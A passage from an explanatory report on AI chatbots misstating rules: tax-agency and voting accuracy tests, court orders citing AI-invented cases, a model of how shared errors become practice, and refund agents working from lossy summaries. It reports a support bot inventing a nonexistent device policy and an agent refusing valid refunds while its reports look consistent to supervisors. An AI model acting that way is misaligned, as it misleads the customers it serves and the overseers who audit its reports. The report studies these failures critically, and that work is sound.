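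The auditors then asked Charlie, the agency's own chatbot, six questions, two from each area. Charlie, which worked from prepared content, got two right, while other AI tools publicly available online got five right.

Six questions are far too few to establish an accuracy rate. Even if they were a random sample, two right answers would be consistent with a true accuracy of about 4 to 78 per cent, and five with 36 to almost 100 per cent. The comparison with staff is a little more informative. If the three areas count equally, staff got about 42 per cent of the auditors' questions right, equivalent to two and a half out of six, so Charlie did about as badly. A tool no better than the staff would get at least five right only about one time in twenty. That is some evidence that the public AI tools are more accurate than the phone line, provided the six questions were about as hard as the ones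 the auditors asked by phone.

Charlie's score may reflect its coverage more than its reliability. Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, told a parliamentary committee that Charlie had only general information on personal income tax, so it struggled with business questions (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*).

In November 2025 the agency upgraded Charlie to generative AI, which composes its own answers. Nardi (2025) reported in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* that tests before the release suggested an accuracy of "approximately 90%". The agency said it couldn't determine exactly how many questions the new version had answered correctly without reviewing every transcript. But it could estimate the accuracy to within about three percentage points by checking 400 transcripts chosen at random.

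The 90 per cent figure also depends on which questions the agency used. Since 2019 it has reported accuracy and quality rates above 87 per cent for its phone staff. The auditors' much lower figures can also be correct, because most calls are about accounts. A chatbot that answers many questions about how to sign in could likewise score 90 per cent and still do badly on questions about who qualifies for a deduction.

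Callers who got wrong answers were mostly not corrected. In one case the agency's reviewers noticed that an agent had misinformed a caller, but nobody contacted the caller to correct the mistake. A tax lawyer told the radio station CJME that people who file incorrectly because of bad advice from the call centre have no legal recourse. Incomplete, inaccurate or unclear information from agents was among the most prominent complaints in the year to March 2026, according to the Office of the Taxpayers' Ombudsperson's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026). Someone who uses a chatbot instead of this phone line may well be better informed, even if the chatbot is wrong one time in ten.

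### Newer tests

Early tests of AI systems on legal questions went much worse. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), a study by Stanford researchers, found that GPT-4 gave false answers to 58 per cent of specific questions about US court cases, and Meta's Llama 2 to 88 per cent. The models answered from memory, and the test included questions few members of the public need answered, such as who wrote a particular judgment. In a test of five models on voting rules early in 2024, half of the answers were rated inaccurate, according to Fast Company's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election*.

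Today's AI systems can search the web and make few mistakes on simple questions. States United, a US democracy group, put common voter questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI search for *AI and Elections* (2026). In autumn 2025, 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 per cent of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the group found no errors in 402 responses about voting, mostly in three states. Google's perfect score is partly artificial, because in February it began answering many election queries with only a list of links, which can't misstate a rule. ChatGPT's score is more impressive, though ChatGPT left declared candidates out of 89 per cent of its answers about who was running for governor.

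A harder test in June 2026 produced many more errors. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six companies' free default models 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten US states. They had first compiled full answers from official sources, including deadlines and exceptions. In English, 71 per cent of the models' answers were accurate and complete, 16 per cent left out something a voter would need, and 12 per cent were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 per cent accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61 per cent. When they asked the same questions in Spanish, the overall share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55 per cent, mainly because the answers left out more.

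The two voting studies asked different kinds of questions, so their results don't really conflict. States United asked about basics such as registration and election dates. De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states with recent changes, lawsuits or controversies, and asked about situations such as a voter missing the deadline for changing an address. The error rates they found are probably higher than the national average, but voters are also likely to need help in these situations.

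AI tools also made mistakes about British consumer rules. In September 2025 the consumer group Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and travel to six tools, and its experts gave them overall scores from 55 to 71 per cent. These scores combine accuracy with qualities such as clarity and usefulness, so they don't show what share of the answers were wrong. On accuracy alone, the best tool for money questions scored 67 per cent.

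Trials of a Canadian government service called AI Answers were more encouraging. The service looks up federal web pages as it answers and uses no other sources. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025), which built it, tested it with real visitors, who asked 7,851 questions about matters such as immigration, unemployment benefits and tax. Reviewers checked the answers to about 30 per cent of the questions and found 94 per cent accurate in the first trial, 95 per cent in the second and 96.7 per cent in the third. The results again depend on the standard used, since only 80.5 per cent of answers in the second trial were fully correct and useful. Reviewers from the departments concerned did much of the checking. Working in those departments gave them the expertise to spot mistakes but may also have made them lenient.

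None of these tests reports separate results for tenancy law, although many people have a lease and few have a lawyer.

### Where the mistakes come from

Outdated law explains many of the voting errors. In Arizona, election officials who can't match the signature on a postal ballot give the voter a few days to confirm it. The limit used to be five business days after a federal election, but for 2026 it was five calendar days. Five of the six models gave the old limit in at least one language. Under that limit, the November 2026 deadline would have been Tuesday the 10th instead of Sunday the 8th, so a voter who believed the chatbot and went in on Monday would have been too late. In Minnesota, the models' answers were often wrong about who can witness an absentee ballot. They limited it to registered Minnesota voters and notaries, but since 2024 any adult US citizen can be a witness.

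Professional legal sources go out of date in the same way. Eric Swidey, of the US company Third Wave Systems, collected citations from four models' answers to legal questions and confirmed that 441 of them referred to real cases. Thirty of these, or 6.8 per cent, were to decisions that later courts had overruled, vacated or otherwise treated negatively. Some of the 30 may not be mistakes, since a case overruled on one issue can still be good law on another. But the problem is easy to miss, because a reader who looks up such a case will find that it exists.

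Searching official websites helps only if officials keep them current. While checking AI Answers, the department that runs unemployment benefits found that its own pages gave outdated instructions for submitting forms, so a chatbot that summarised them accurately would still have misled people.

Dropped exceptions have a different cause, often the breadth of the question. Utah asks postal voters to write four digits of an identification number on the ballot envelope, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. They also asked three broader questions about voting by mail. Nine of the 36 answers mentioned the four digits, and only four of those nine explained the alternative. Someone who suspects there is an exception can ask about it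 and will probably get a good answer, but the people who most need to hear about it don't know to ask.

Users also leave out facts that would trigger an exception. In a small pilot study reported in *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 students read about a real Chinese civil case for two minutes and then wrote to a legal assistant as if they were the claimant. Law students included 87 per cent of the details that mattered to the dispute, and the other students included 68 per cent. Three AI models received consultations with such gaps. Their replies mentioned that important details were missing only 4 to 7 per cent of the time, and in more than a third of cases they simply predicted the verdict.

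Real questions can contain even less detail. In 2023 a Czech legal group let the public put legal questions to GPT-4. Kuk and Harasta (2025), in *LLMs & Legal Aid*, had a model sort the 3,847 questions, and it classed about 70 per cent as containing no facts about the user's situation. The tool didn't allow follow-up questions, so people may have written to it as they would to a search engine. If the question is just "rent" or "divorce", even a perfect system can give only the general rule.

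The missing fact may be where the user lives. People generally have six years to sue over a faulty kettle in England, but five in Scotland. Someone in Glasgow who asks how long they have, without mentioning Scotland, could easily get the English answer and miss the deadline. The voting tests probably understate this problem, because De la Fuente and colleagues asked about each state separately and made each query appear to come from that state. Not every user's phone or browser will indicate where they are.

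A false premise in the question can do the same damage. Which? asked how to invest "my £25k annual ISA allowance", although people in Britain can put at most £20,000 a year into these tax-free accounts. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led the user to pay in £5,000 too much. Lewis described this kind of accommodation, except that here the chatbot accepts what the user says.

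Models are much better at rejecting false claims that have been in the news. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions based on well-known allegations, such as voter-roll tampering, and the models refuted the claim in 91 per cent of their English answers. Journalists have debunked those stories many times, but nobody fact-checks one saver's wrong idea about an allowance.

### Do people notice?

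In a survey of 4,189 UK adults for Which?, 51 per cent said they used AI to search the web, and nearly half of those users said they trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent. About one in eight of all respondents said they always or often relied on AI for legal advice.

Eike Schneiders and colleagues tested trust in legal advice more directly in *Objection Overruled!* (2025), using three experiments with 288 people in total. Participants who didn't know who had written the advice were more willing to act on ChatGPT's than on a lawyer's. Those who did know were about equally willing to act on either. Participants asked to tell the two apart scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The experiments measured what people said they would do and weren't designed to test whether people would catch a wrong answer.

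In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, not law, and a chatbot set up to get three of them wrong. It might, for example, rank Venezuela second in South America for plant biodiversity, when the answer is Colombia. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited. Some checked every answer and others never did. Their existing views of chatbots mattered more than anything about the answer itself. More people agreed with the wrong answers when the chatbot's manner was warm and friendly than when it was neutral.

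Only ten pence was at stake per question, so people had little reason to check. They would presumably take more care over a tax bill, but they would also find the answer harder to judge. In the experiment, consulting a second AI system was associated with higher accuracy, while ordinary web searches were not. That is encouraging only if the second system doesn't share the first one's mistake. The researchers had written the wrong answers themselves, so another chatbot was unlikely to repeat them. But an Arizona voter who checked one chatbot's deadline against another's could easily have got the same outdated answer twice.

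### What leases do to tenants

Research on contracts gives better evidence of how people behave when a document misstates their rights. For a 2017 article, the legal scholar Meirav Furth-Matzkin examined 70 Boston-area residential leases and found that landlords often used terms courts would not enforce. For example, a lease might make the tenant pay for repairs when the law makes the landlord pay regardless of what the parties agree.

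She then tested the effect of such terms in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (2019). In her experiment, tenants were about eight times as likely to bear a cost that the law puts on the landlord if their lease contained an unenforceable term saying they had to. The term worked because the tenants believed it. An over-strict answer from a chatbot could work the same way, though a signed lease probably carries more weight. But a tenant who asks a chatbot about the clause may also learn that it doesn't bind them.

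In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud* (2020), Furth-Matzkin and Roseanna Sommers studied the opposite situation, where a seller tells customers one thing and the fine print contradicts it. The law often protects people deceived in this way, but laypeople tended to think the fine print bound them anyway. After seeing it, they were less inclined to sue, complain or warn others. Telling them about the laws against deception helped only partly.

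Moffatt's persistence with Air Canada therefore looks unusual. Most customers who hear from a chatbot that they have 60 days to return a kettle, and then see "30 days" in the terms, will probably blame themselves for not reading the terms and may never make a claim, even if they have a good one.

### The device limit that Cursor never had

In April 2025 a developer contacted Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, because the software kept logging them out when they switched computers. The company's AI support bot, "Sam", replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device, but no such policy existed. The trade publication PYMNTS reports in *Courts to Companies* that the invented rule spread on Reddit and Hacker News before Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell corrected it and told customers they could use several machines.

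Cursor had no one-device rule and never tried to enforce one, but Ars Technica reported at the time that several users had said on Reddit they were cancelling their subscriptions because of the supposed rule. Their posts don't show how many went through with it. The false rule was believable partly because it seemed to explain why the software was logging people out.

Cursor heard about the mistake quickly because its customers were programmers who share their experiences in public and were angry enough to complain. A customer less inclined to complain might have left the second laptop at home or paid for another subscription, and neither response would have given the company a reason to check its bot's answers.

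### Mistakes that leave no record

Permissive misstatements tend to come to light because people act on them and are refused. A customer who thinks the refund limit is 60 days asks for a refund on day 45, and the clerk says no. Moffatt, the Idaho farmers and the retired welder Richmond all reached court this way. But if the customer thinks the limit is 14 days, they stay at home on day 20. The shop refuses nothing, and the customer has no reason to complain or consult a lawyer because they don't know they could have claimed a refund.

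The voting errors show the same difference. If an Arizona voter comes in on the Monday to confirm a signature, the ballot is rejected and included in the official count of rejected ballots. But a Minnesota voter who gives up because they wrongly think their witness must be a registered voter, and can't find one, is counted only as someone who didn't vote.

People do sometimes discover over-strict mistakes. Ann Hansen eventually found out that the Social Security official had misinformed her, and she sued for the missed payments. But somebody has to discover such a mistake before anyone can complain about it, so lawsuits and complaints will overstate the share of misstatements that are too generous. That makes them a poor guide to which kind does more harm.

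Some over-strict answers take almost no effort to obey. Models' answers about Pennsylvania included a warning that officials could reject a postal ballot just because the voter's date on the envelope was wrong or missing, although a court had ruled in 2025 that they couldn't. A voter who believes this writes the date, which takes a few seconds. The harm is much greater when a wrong answer stops someone from applying at all.

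### From wrong answers to changed decisions

No study has measured how often a wrong answer about a rule changes what someone does. The accuracy tests cover only the chatbot's replies, and the experiments on whether people rely on AI answers use invented situations or trivia.

People asked Charlie more than 18 million questions in nearly six years, or about three million a year. If the new version answers a similar number and gets 10 per cent wrong, it will give about 300,000 wrong answers a year. Many of these will be about signing in, or will reach people who check elsewhere or whom the mistake doesn't affect. The wrong answers could change what 3,000 people a year pay or claim, if one in a hundred has that effect, or 60,000, if one in five does, and nothing published so far rules out either figure.

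The first Canadian trial of AI Answers hints that people rely on what a chatbot tells them. Of the people who gave feedback, 22 per cent said they no longer needed to phone or visit a government office, so the chatbot's answer had settled their question, at least for the time being. The published results don't show how many of them had received a wrong answer, and people who fill in feedback forms aren't typical users.

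A tax agency could find out more than an outside researcher, because it sees the returns people file after getting an answer. When it corrects a wrong answer about a deduction, it could compare the returns of people who asked the question in the weeks before the correction with the returns of people who asked in the weeks after. The comparison would also detect people who had failed to claim something they were owed.

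## How does a wrong version become settled practice?

A mistake becomes settled practice when people who could have corrected it repeat it instead. If only one person acts on a wrong answer, the rule stays the same for everyone else. Courts provide the best evidence of how mistakes become settled, because they publish some of their own along with the corrections.

Nimat Shahid's husband divorced her in Georgia in 2022 after announcing the case in a published notice instead of having the papers delivered to her. She had moved to Texas and asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he hadn't tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused, in an order that relied on two cases that don't exist. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing.

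The husband's lawyer had cited both cases in an earlier filing and appeared to have drafted the order for the judge. She then defended the order in a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The appeal judges suspected AI use but made no finding on it, and they fined her $2,500, the most their rules allow.

Judges in many US state courts ask a lawyer in the case to draft the order for them to sign. The law professor Eugene Volokh wrote about Shahid's case in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)*. He had never before seen an appeal court note that a judge had cited a case that AI had likely made up. Within a year it had happened twice more in Georgia alone.

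The Georgia Supreme Court's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026) concerned a woman serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes. A prosecutor used AI to draft the briefs opposing a new trial and the proposed order denying one, and did not check the citations. The judge's order contained at least nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. In May 2026 the justices suspended the prosecutor from practising before them for six months, cancelled the order, and told the trial judge to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had written.

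Five weeks later, the appeal court decided *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, which arose from three race discrimination suits by Black former school principals. *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court* (Elletson, 2026) reports that the court overturned the trial judge's order and held that the school district was immune from some of the claims. The principals' lawyer had drafted the order. In a passage quoted in Berman's *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, the appeal court said the order relied on at least one invented case, ignored binding Georgia precedent, misquoted real cases and confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination. Given the other errors, the invented case may have made little difference to the result.

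### The order that stood

An order that relied on invented cases survived review by the California Court of Appeal in *Torres Campos v. Munoz* (2026). The case concerned a dog called Kyra, who lived with Leslie Munoz after she and Joan Pablo Torres Campos split up. Torres asked for shared custody. A friend had sent Munoz a Reddit article about pet custody, which described "Marriage of Twigg", a case that does not exist, as a landmark ruling of the California Supreme Court. According to the article, custody decisions had to consider the emotional well-being and stability of the people involved.

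Munoz's cousin, a lawyer who represented her for free, cited Twigg in a letter, along with a second case that was not real as cited. Munoz then cited Twigg in a written statement to the court. After a hearing, the court refused Torres's request and asked his lawyer to write the order. Torres's lawyer cited both cases in the order, which the court approved.

Torres's side first pointed out the problem on appeal. The appeal judges agreed that the family court had abused its discretion by relying on invented cases. But they held that Torres had forfeited the objection. His lawyer had a duty to check the citations, yet had put them in the order and never objected to them. On 5 March 2026 the judges affirmed the order, so Torres has no right to see Kyra. They also fined Munoz's lawyer $5,000. When challenged, she had insisted that Twigg was real and supplied more invented details. She later conceded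 that some of those details may have come from AI tools. Nobody has established whether AI also invented Twigg.

A case that never happened therefore helped decide what a court would allow Torres. Other pet owners in California are unaffected, because the appeal judges declared in a published opinion that Twigg is not a real case. The judges did not say it was improper to consider well-being and stability. State law gives judges discretion over pets, and a higher court could still approve the same test for its own reasons. The test would then be good law, much as Horace Wood's sentence about employment became law in New York.

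*Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) describes how Twigg looked more reliable each time somebody copied it into a more official document. Munoz's lawyer told the appeal court she had assumed someone had already vetted the citations in the court's own record. Mixon, a lawyer who works for another California appeal court, insists that official handling cannot make an invented case valid. That is true of Twigg, but the order that relied on it does bind Torres, for the reason Hart gave about final rulings.

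### What stopped the mistakes

In the three Georgia cases, the appeal court corrected the errors. Shahid's lawyer had checked the citations and told the judges about them, and in the murder case the justices questioned the prosecutor about them at the hearing. Shahid could challenge the order because her own side had not drafted it. She had no transcript of the trial court hearing, which would normally have hurt her appeal because appeal judges presume that a trial judge followed the law. But the Georgia court held that two invented cases in the order itself were enough to rebut that presumption.

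Other mistakes came to light because the opposing side read the ruling closely. A public database kept by the researcher Charlotin listed 1,502 court decisions about AI-invented material by May 2026. Most concern lawyers or people representing themselves, but a few concern judges. In July 2025 a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an opinion after the defendants listed its errors in a letter. The same month, a federal judge in Mississippi replaced an order about a state law on diversity programmes. He called the mistakes clerical and declined to explain further, but later blamed his law clerk in response to a congressional inquiry. In October 2026 an appeals court vacated a later injunction in the Mississippi case and reassigned the case (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

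A database like this can only include mistakes that somebody caught. Most people who lose in a trial court don't appeal, and a losing side without a lawyer may never look up the cases cited in the order. An invented case is also easier to catch than a dropped exception, because a search for its citation finds nothing.

Since September 2025, a California standard has said that judges who use generative AI should verify what it produces, including material that others prepare for them. Mixon thought this also covered orders that lawyers draft. On the day his article appeared, the appeal judges added a passage to a footnote of the Torres opinion, which the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints. They read the standard as covering only AI use by judges and their staff, but said that checking lawyers' drafts was equally important.

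### Judges who ask a chatbot themselves

Some judges have also asked a chatbot what the law means. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge in the American South, did so in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024). A girl had hurt herself on a ground-level trampoline that James Snell had installed in a customer's garden, and Snell's insurance covered "landscaping". Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing such a trampoline was landscaping, and it answered that it could be.

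The answer did not decide the case, which Snell lost because he had said in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational equipment. Newsom described his experiment in a separate opinion and suggested that judges might use chatbots alongside dictionaries. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, which involved a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier, he asked three chatbots ten times each what "physically restrained" means. Those answers did not decide the case either, because existing precedent settled it.

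Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had argued for this method in *Generative Interpretation* (2024), which tested it on contract disputes. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of writing, so it may be a better guide to how people use a word than whichever dictionary a judge happens to pick. It is also cheap, which helps people who can't afford expert witnesses or a survey. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky went further, giving Anthropic's model Claude whole case files and asking it to write the judgments.

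In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein re-examined several of these experiments and found that small changes to the model, its settings or the question could reverse the outcome. They call this a "reliability gap" and compare the experiments to a survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. They also describe an "epistemic gap", meaning that even a perfectly consistent method may measure the wrong thing. A survey of cereal eaters can't find the temperature of the sun, however many people take part. Likewise, a model's prediction of the next words may not match what a law means to the people who have to follow it.

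Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, found that a judge could get opposite answers from a chatbot by wording a question slightly differently, perhaps without meaning to. They advise judges not to ask chatbots directly what a legal term means, but accept using a model to look for overlooked arguments. They also list judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan who have already used chatbots to interpret the law.

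Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tried to address both gaps in a 2024 study. They asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times whether each of various objects, such as a bicycle or a skateboard, was a "vehicle", and compared the answers with a survey of more than 2,800 people. Some prompts failed, and one worked much better than the rest. This is far better evidence than a single question to ChatGPT. But a prompt that works for "vehicle" may not work for "landscaping", and a judge who needs a survey to check the chatbot's answers could use the survey instead.

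Newer models may well answer more consistently than the ones in these experiments, which would narrow the reliability gap but could make errors harder to notice. If a chatbot gives different judges different answers, they will disagree, and an appeal court will probably have to examine the question. That disagreement may never arise if they all get the same wrong answer. This is correlated error, the same mistake made in many conversations at once because they share one model or source.

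Catanzaro argues in *The Dead Law Theory* that the whole debate about reliability is misplaced, because a language model manipulates symbols without any access to what they mean. In his view, asking it to interpret a law is a category error, however good the technology gets. He partly blames originalism, the view that a legal text keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted. He argues that judges who treat meaning as a fact about past usage can't consistently reject a machine that measures usage.

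This is a serious argument against letting a model decide cases, but a less convincing one against treating its answer as evidence, since judges have long consulted dictionaries, which don't understand words either.

### What later models read

Catanzaro also predicts that AI-written text will fill the material later models learn from, and that the resulting decline will eliminate "marginal claims" first. He says these are the claims that life and liberty depend on.

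Wrong answers can reach a later AI system in two ways. A chatbot that searches the web may find a page that repeats another chatbot's mistake and pass it on within hours. The other way is through training, which takes longer. People put a wrong answer into web pages, forms and court filings, a developer collects some of this text, and the next model learns from it.

An error has already spread by the faster route. In March 2023 *The Verge* reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot was telling people that Google had shut down its own chatbot, Bard. Bing had relied on a news article about a tweet. In that tweet, Bard itself had made the claim, citing a joke on an internet forum. Bing soon began giving the right answer, but a mistake about an obscure filing deadline would get far less press coverage.

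The evidence on training comes mainly from experiments. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text written by the previous one. Quality fell with each generation, and rare content disappeared first. This fits Catanzaro's prediction, because fewer texts mention an exception than mention the rule. But the later models were trained on little or none of the original human writing. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, also in 2024, that models did not collapse in this way if the original texts stayed in the training data and the AI-written text was added to them. Statutes and judgments stay online, so a general loss of legal knowledge seems unlikely.

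A particular mistake could still spread, because a model may be trained on one statute and a thousand pages that paraphrase it. In April 2025 the marketing software company Ahrefs ran an AI detector on 900,000 new web pages and found some AI-written text on about three-quarters of them. Detectors make mistakes, and the result doesn't measure how many of those pages misstate a rule. Nobody seems to have traced a wrong statement of law from one model's answers into what a later model learned.

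Corrections also become training data. The *Shahid* opinion ends with a list of invented cases, and the *Torres Campos* opinion gives Twigg's citation many times while explaining that it is false. A model trained on the complete opinion should learn that Twigg isn't real, but one trained on only a fragment might not.

### A shared mistake in numbers

A small model helps to show when a widespread mistake would last. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration.

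Suppose the law lets tenants leave with one month's notice, but an AI system says they must give two. A landlord and a tenant both lose out if they plan on different notice periods, because the result is a dispute or an empty flat. They do fairly well if both plan on two months, and best if both plan on one. The table shows what each person gains.

| | The other person plans on one month | The other person plans on two months |
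|---|---|---|
| Plans on one month (the written rule) | 3 | 0 |
| Plans on two months (the wrong version) | 0 | 2 |

Let q be the share of people who plan on two months, and suppose that people deal with each other at random. Someone who follows the written rule can expect to gain 3(1 − q), and someone who follows the wrong version can expect to gain 2q. The wrong version has the larger expected gain when 2q is greater than 3(1 − q), or when q is above 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6.

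Suppose that 80 per cent of people ask the same AI system, and that it gets this question wrong 90 per cent of the time. If they all act on its answers and everybody else follows the law, the share of people following the mistake, q, is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Someone who follows the law can then expect 0.84, compared with 1.44 for someone who follows the mistake. Even people who know the law have a reason to follow the wrong version, so q rises towards 1, and everyone ends up with 2 instead of the 3 they would each get if everyone followed the law.

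If people instead ask many clerks, who each independently get the answer wrong 10 per cent of the time, q is about 0.1. Planning on two months then brings only 0.2, compared with 2.7 for planning on one, so the mistake dies out.

The AI system has a much higher error rate on this question than the clerks do, but it could do just as much damage even if it were slightly more accurate than them overall. Suppose there are 100 such rules. The clerks get each one wrong 10 per cent of the time, so no mistake takes hold. The AI system is always right about 90 of the rules and wrong 90 per cent of the time about the other ten, so its overall error rate is 9 per cent. It would score better than the clerks on an ordinary accuracy test, but its errors would change ten rules in practice.

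Enforcement can prevent this. Suppose people who follow the wrong version face an expected penalty of 1, such as a 10 per cent chance of losing 10. They now gain 2q − 1, and the threshold rises to (3 + 1)/5 = 0.8. Since q is only 0.72, people do better by going back to the written rule.

The penalty has to come early, though. At a q of 0.72, any expected penalty above 0.6 is enough to make people switch. But once everyone plans on two months, a person who is alone in going back to one month gains nothing, while a person who stays with the mistake and faces an expected penalty of 1 still gains 2 − 1 = 1. The penalty would then have to be more than 2 to make people switch. There may be no penalty at all if the officials who enforce the rule ask the same AI system.

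### Why people follow a rule that others follow

McAdams, who tested GPT on the word "vehicle", is better known for a theory about why people obey laws that nobody enforces. In *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), he argues that a law can act as a focal point, a solution that stands out so clearly that people expect each other to choose it. Two drivers approaching a junction both want to avoid a crash. With a give-way sign, each knows what the other will probably do, so the sign is useful even when no police are around.

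McAdams and the psychologist Janice Nadler tested the idea in a 2005 experiment. Pairs of people played a game in which each wanted the other to back down, but both did badly if neither did. A message that pointed to one outcome made that outcome more likely, even when the players knew that a random mechanical process had chosen it. A message can therefore coordinate two people without any authority, as long as both see it.

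A chatbot's answer usually doesn't meet that last condition, because a tenant can't see what the landlord's chatbot said. This isn't a problem in the small model, where people learn from how their dealings turn out. An AI system would be a much stronger focal point if people came to assume that everyone asks it.

The mistake could last even longer if the AI system learned from what people do. Juan Perdomo and colleagues analysed this kind of feedback in *Performative Prediction* (2020). For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it may charge a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. They call a predictive model performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data that appear once people are using it, so retraining it on those data leaves it unchanged. A stable model isn't necessarily the best one, because a different model could have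 led to different data and predicted those more accurately.

In the tenancy example, suppose everyone now gives two months' notice and a developer trains the AI system to predict what people do. "Two months" is then a stable answer, meaning that retraining won't change it. "One month" would have been equally stable if everyone had followed the law. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable point if, among other conditions, the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. The tenancy example doesn't meet that condition near the threshold. If the system gets the question wrong 74 per cent of the time, q starts at 0.592 and the mistake dies out, but at 76 per cent, q starts at 0.608 and the mistake takes over.

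All of this depends on the developer judging the system by what people do or write. If the developer instead checks the system's answers against the statute, "two months" counts as an error even when the whole town agrees with it.

### When the model fails

The result depends most on the assumption that people gain by following the same rule. This is plausible for notice periods, and to some extent for courts, since judges have reasons to follow one another's rulings, but it is wrong for many of the rules people ask about. A shop with a 30-day refund limit gains nothing by matching customers who believe in 60 days. A tax auditor applies the tax code however many people have misread it, so a taxpayer gains nothing by sharing the majority's mistake.

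The model also assumes that everyone who gets a wrong answer acts on it. If only half do, q starts at 0.36 and the mistake dies out. It survives only if more than five in six act on the answer, and nobody has measured how many do.

The fact that 80 per cent of people use a single system matters less because different systems often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The outdated Arizona voting deadline is an example of a shared error in election law.

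A mistake could also take hold in one neighbourhood while q for the whole country was well below 0.6, if the tenants and landlords there mostly deal with each other and use the same chatbot. It might take years, because most tenants give notice only occasionally and have little chance to learn from the result. A letting agent who handles hundreds of tenancies would learn much sooner, and the agent's standard form could then spread either the right version of the rule or the wrong one.

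## What happens when an AI agent acts on its own misreading of a rule?

An AI agent that handles refunds reads the policy, decides the customer's case and sends the answer. If it misreads the policy, the wrong version immediately becomes the effective rule for that customer, whether or not the customer believes it. By contrast, if a letting agent prints the wrong notice period in a standard form, the mistake takes effect only when other people act on it.

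Suppose a shop lets customers return goods within 30 days, or within a year if the goods are faulty. A customer's kettle starts to leak, and on day 40 the customer asks the shop's AI agent for a £40 refund. The agent looks up the policy, shortens it to save space and works from the short version.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrieve the policy | Returns within 30 days; faulty goods within a year |
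| Summarise it | Returns within 30 days |
| Apply it | 40 days is too late, so refuse |
| Report to the customer | "We accept returns within 30 days, so we can't refund this kettle." |

Only the summary contains a mistake. The refusal follows from the summary, and the message accurately states the rule the agent applied. A supervisor who compares the message with the decision will find that they match, and so will a second agent that reads the case notes instead of the policy. If the agent reuses the summary in later cases, it will refuse everyone who returns a faulty product after day 30.

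*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) sets out a formal theory of when an AI system may rely on a message. Under this theory, a summary that changes the original claim is a new message and needs its own checks. The refund agent would have to check "returns within 30 days" against the policy before refusing anyone. If no summary short enough to fit can keep the exception, the agent is not allowed to decide the case from a summary.

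They also work out how much detail a system can safely discard. The refund agent can treat a leaking kettle and a kettle with a broken switch as the same thing, because the policy gives both a year, but it can't merge faulty goods with unwanted ones. If each rule depends on a single fact, a computer can efficiently find the smallest set of distinctions that leaves every important answer unchanged. If rules combine two facts, such as "faulty" and "bought within a year", even deciding whether it is safe to merge two cases is coNP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case. The theory assumes somebody has already translated the policy into formal rules, so the shop can't use it to check whether a model has understood the English.

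### A check on an earlier draft

The paper's main example is a passport renewal, in which an agent helps a woman called Oma with her application. The agent checks her draft and marks the form as ready, but she then changes one of the required answers. The "passed" result stays in the agent's context, the text it works from. If the agent submits the form because of that result, it is relying on a true statement about the draft before the edit.

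Under Alglave and Cousot's rules, the agent needs current evidence about the edited draft and, separately, authority to submit it. A note that Oma agreed to the submission is not itself her permission, because she may have changed her mind or agreed only to the earlier version. Their paper's title makes the same point by quoting the caption of Magritte's painting of a pipe, "This is not a pipe."

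The agent may not be able to tell whether Oma has edited the form. If it can't, a safe system has to refuse to submit the form either way. Better tools would let the agent submit the unedited form and stop only when something had changed.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, tested what happens when a successful check goes out of date. They made 248 changes to things that earlier checks depended on. When their system had no way of cancelling old checks, it accepted the outdated result every time. When it could cancel them, it never accepted an outdated result, and it recovered 95.6 per cent of the tasks after repairs. The 100 per cent failure rate isn't surprising, since the first version didn't look for changes, but a refund agent that reads the policy once and saves its notes has the same weakness.

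### Who says the job is done?

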